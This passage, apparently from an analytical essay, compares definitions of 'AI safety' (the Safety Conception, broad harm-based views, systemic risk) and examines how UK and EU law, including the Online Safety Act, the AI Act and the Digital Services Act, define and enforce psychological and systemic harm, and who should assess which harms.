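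Deepak P., by contrast, fears that a *narrow* idea of safety, limited to visible malfunctions, will make AI that does structural harm look safe. An insurer could call its pricing model safe because it never crashes and resists hackers, even though it charges one ethnic group more. He disagrees with Khlaaf and Myers West about a lot, but both sides fear that people will trust a safety label that covers less than they think.

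### All harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. On this view, AI safety covers bias, privacy and economic harm, as well as pandemics and systems that escape human control.

The definition excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over whom, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve democracy, because none of this research aims mainly to reduce harm.

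They judge a definition by whether it explains what existing research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. For the second test, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically rank some useful projects lower.

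That conclusion is nearly true by definition, because a community that always picks the most useful project will do better than one that can't. It matters in practice only if calling everything "safety" would make real funders and officials choose that way, and Albergotti's point about politics is a reason to doubt that it would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the fear that work on catastrophes would lose out. They argue that it will still come first if it prevents more harm, though they suspect that it would not come first.

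They are also defining a field of research, not an assessment of a product. A field can include philosophical debates that are never settled, but somebody has to finish an assessment and sign it. A university could therefore adopt the Safety Conception for its research centre while its engineers followed Fearnley and colleagues in assessing a hospital's chatbot, without contradiction.

### The defence of a broad definition

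Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, made the best-known case for assessing a broad range of harms. They argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that a purely technical agenda cannot deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and that researchers also need to study the social systems around it. The Dutch benefits scandal fits their argument, since no improvement to the risk model would have given the families a way to appeal.

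Nelson also disputes Albergotti's claim that for most of the previous decade, "AI safety" belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe. She replied that the term had always covered a hodgepodge of issues, and that the people trying to narrow it were the ones changing it. She added that several of these issues, such as young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly, have bipartisan support in the United States. That is a decent answer to the worry about politics, though it is more convincing for fraud than for the diversity of generated images.

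In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for an "expansive" definition of AI safety. Davies and Birtwistle, two of its staff, define it in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (2023) to include accidents, misuse, harm in the supply chain (such as poor conditions for workers who label data) and structural harm to politics or the economy. They point out that a definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international rules.

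Their comparison with other industries is less convincing. They say safety in food and medicine protects core values, and give "Will food stay affordable?" as an example. But food safety inspectors look for salmonella and leave prices to other parts of government. A better argument is that testing before release, holding companies to account and consulting the people affected all help with many kinds of harm, so governments can set these up once and reuse them.

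Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, doubts that AI safety has a single meaning. He calls it a "boundary object", a concept that lets different groups work together while each understands it in its own way. He contrasts the White House blueprint, which covers discrimination, with SB 1047, a California bill (later vetoed) aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses. A hiring model that discriminates but could never help to build a weapon would have been acceptable under the bill but not under the blueprint.

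An assessor needs a definite list of harms, although looser agreement is useful at a summit. In August 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for a British AI bill, one of which was who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

### Psychological harm in law

Section 234 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines harm as "physical or psychological harm", the same pair that Fearnley and colleagues propose. The definition includes cumulative harm, so a company can't defend itself by showing that each post was harmless alone.

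The Act does not define psychological harm any further. Osman (2025), in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce ‘psychological harm’ online*, criticises such laws for lacking a clear definition, but Parliament instead put thresholds into particular duties and offences. Companies must protect children from the kinds of content the Act names, such as the promotion of suicide, and from other content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". A person commits the crime of sending a false message only if they intend "non-trivial" harm. Fearnley and colleagues defend their low threshold with a similar argument, that harm should be defined broadly and the decision about how much is too much made separately.

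Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. Fearnley and colleagues quote it as covering "physical or psychological harm", but those words come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The final law refers to "significant harm". An explanatory passage in the Act says this includes serious effects on physical or psychological health or on a person's finances, and can include harm that builds up over time. The final law therefore covers more kinds of harm than the proposal did, but only when the harm is significant.

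Enforcement in Britain has concentrated on things that are easy to check. Ofcom, the regulator, began with an *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced the checks (Ofcom, 2026). The same month, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, X sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles users' complaints about hate and terrorist content.

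Safety engineers would call these barriers. An inspector can check that they are in place, but that doesn't show how much they reduce anyone's distress. They also do little about a child who talks to an AI companion every night. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults are turning to chatbots for companionship. Yet Parliament wrote the 2023 Act mainly for search engines and content that users share with each other, so a chatbot that only talks privately with its user could fall outside many of the Act's duties.

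### Systemic risk in law

The EU requires some companies to assess systemic harm. The strictest duties in its Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. These companies must assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Legislators used reach to decide who has to do an assessment, much as the IEC uses the size of a risk to decide how rigorous the engineering must be.

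The duty to assess has changed at least one product. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened an investigation because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed beforehand whether the app would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and promised that August never to bring them back in the EU, without anyone having to prove that the app had made any child ill.

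Since late 2024, companies have published their risk assessments and audits, so outsiders can at least criticise them. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. These were failures of transparency, so the Commission did not have to decide how much harm X had done to society. In February 2026 it took on a harder case and preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling affect users' well-being.

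The AI Act partly reflects Fearnley and Habli's idea that a system's reach changes the harm it can do. For general-purpose models, it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant effect on the EU market "due to their reach" or due to negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the main test for which models qualify is the amount of computation used in training, and models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to qualify. A smaller model could have a hundred million users and still fall below this threshold, although the number of users is one of several other factors that the Commission can consider.

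Companies' duties under the Act also look narrower than the definition. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but three of the four named risks fit the view that catastrophes should come first. The Commission has been able to fine companies over these duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to say whether the broader part of the definition will make much difference.

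Both EU laws list safety as one of several concerns. Legislators required companies to assess risks to elections and fundamental rights, but did not classify these as safety risks or require safety engineers to assess them.

### Somebody, or safety engineers?

Whether somebody must assess a harm should depend on how serious and likely it is, and on whether the people who suffer it have any other protection. Whether that duty falls to safety engineers depends on more practical matters, such as who has a suitable method, who holds the information and who can change the system.

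For the companion chatbot in the earlier hazard analysis, engineers are well placed to find out why a crisis filter misses a message, but clinicians should decide how much worse a suicide attempt is than a month of low mood. If the same company sells a hiring tool, an employment lawyer can apply the four-fifths rule sooner than an engineer, who would first have to learn its purpose.

Habli and McDermid leave open whether safety engineering should expand or a new profession should take over all of AI safety. Their training centre, which plans to produce 60 doctoral graduates, combines AI and safety science with philosophy, law and social science. Its graduates would be useful for recognising when a problem needs another specialist, but it seems optimistic to expect them to replace clinicians and lawyers.

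Dividing the work is itself a hazard, because each group can assume that another is dealing with a harm. Engineers who find a danger outside their competence should name who they are passing it to and check that the person has accepted it. If nobody accepts it, the company still has to decide whether to release the product, and it should not treat the gap in its assessment as evidence of safety. When the Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system, a safety engineer could truthfully have said that false shortfalls were a matter for accountants and courts, but accountants and courts trusted the system's figures.
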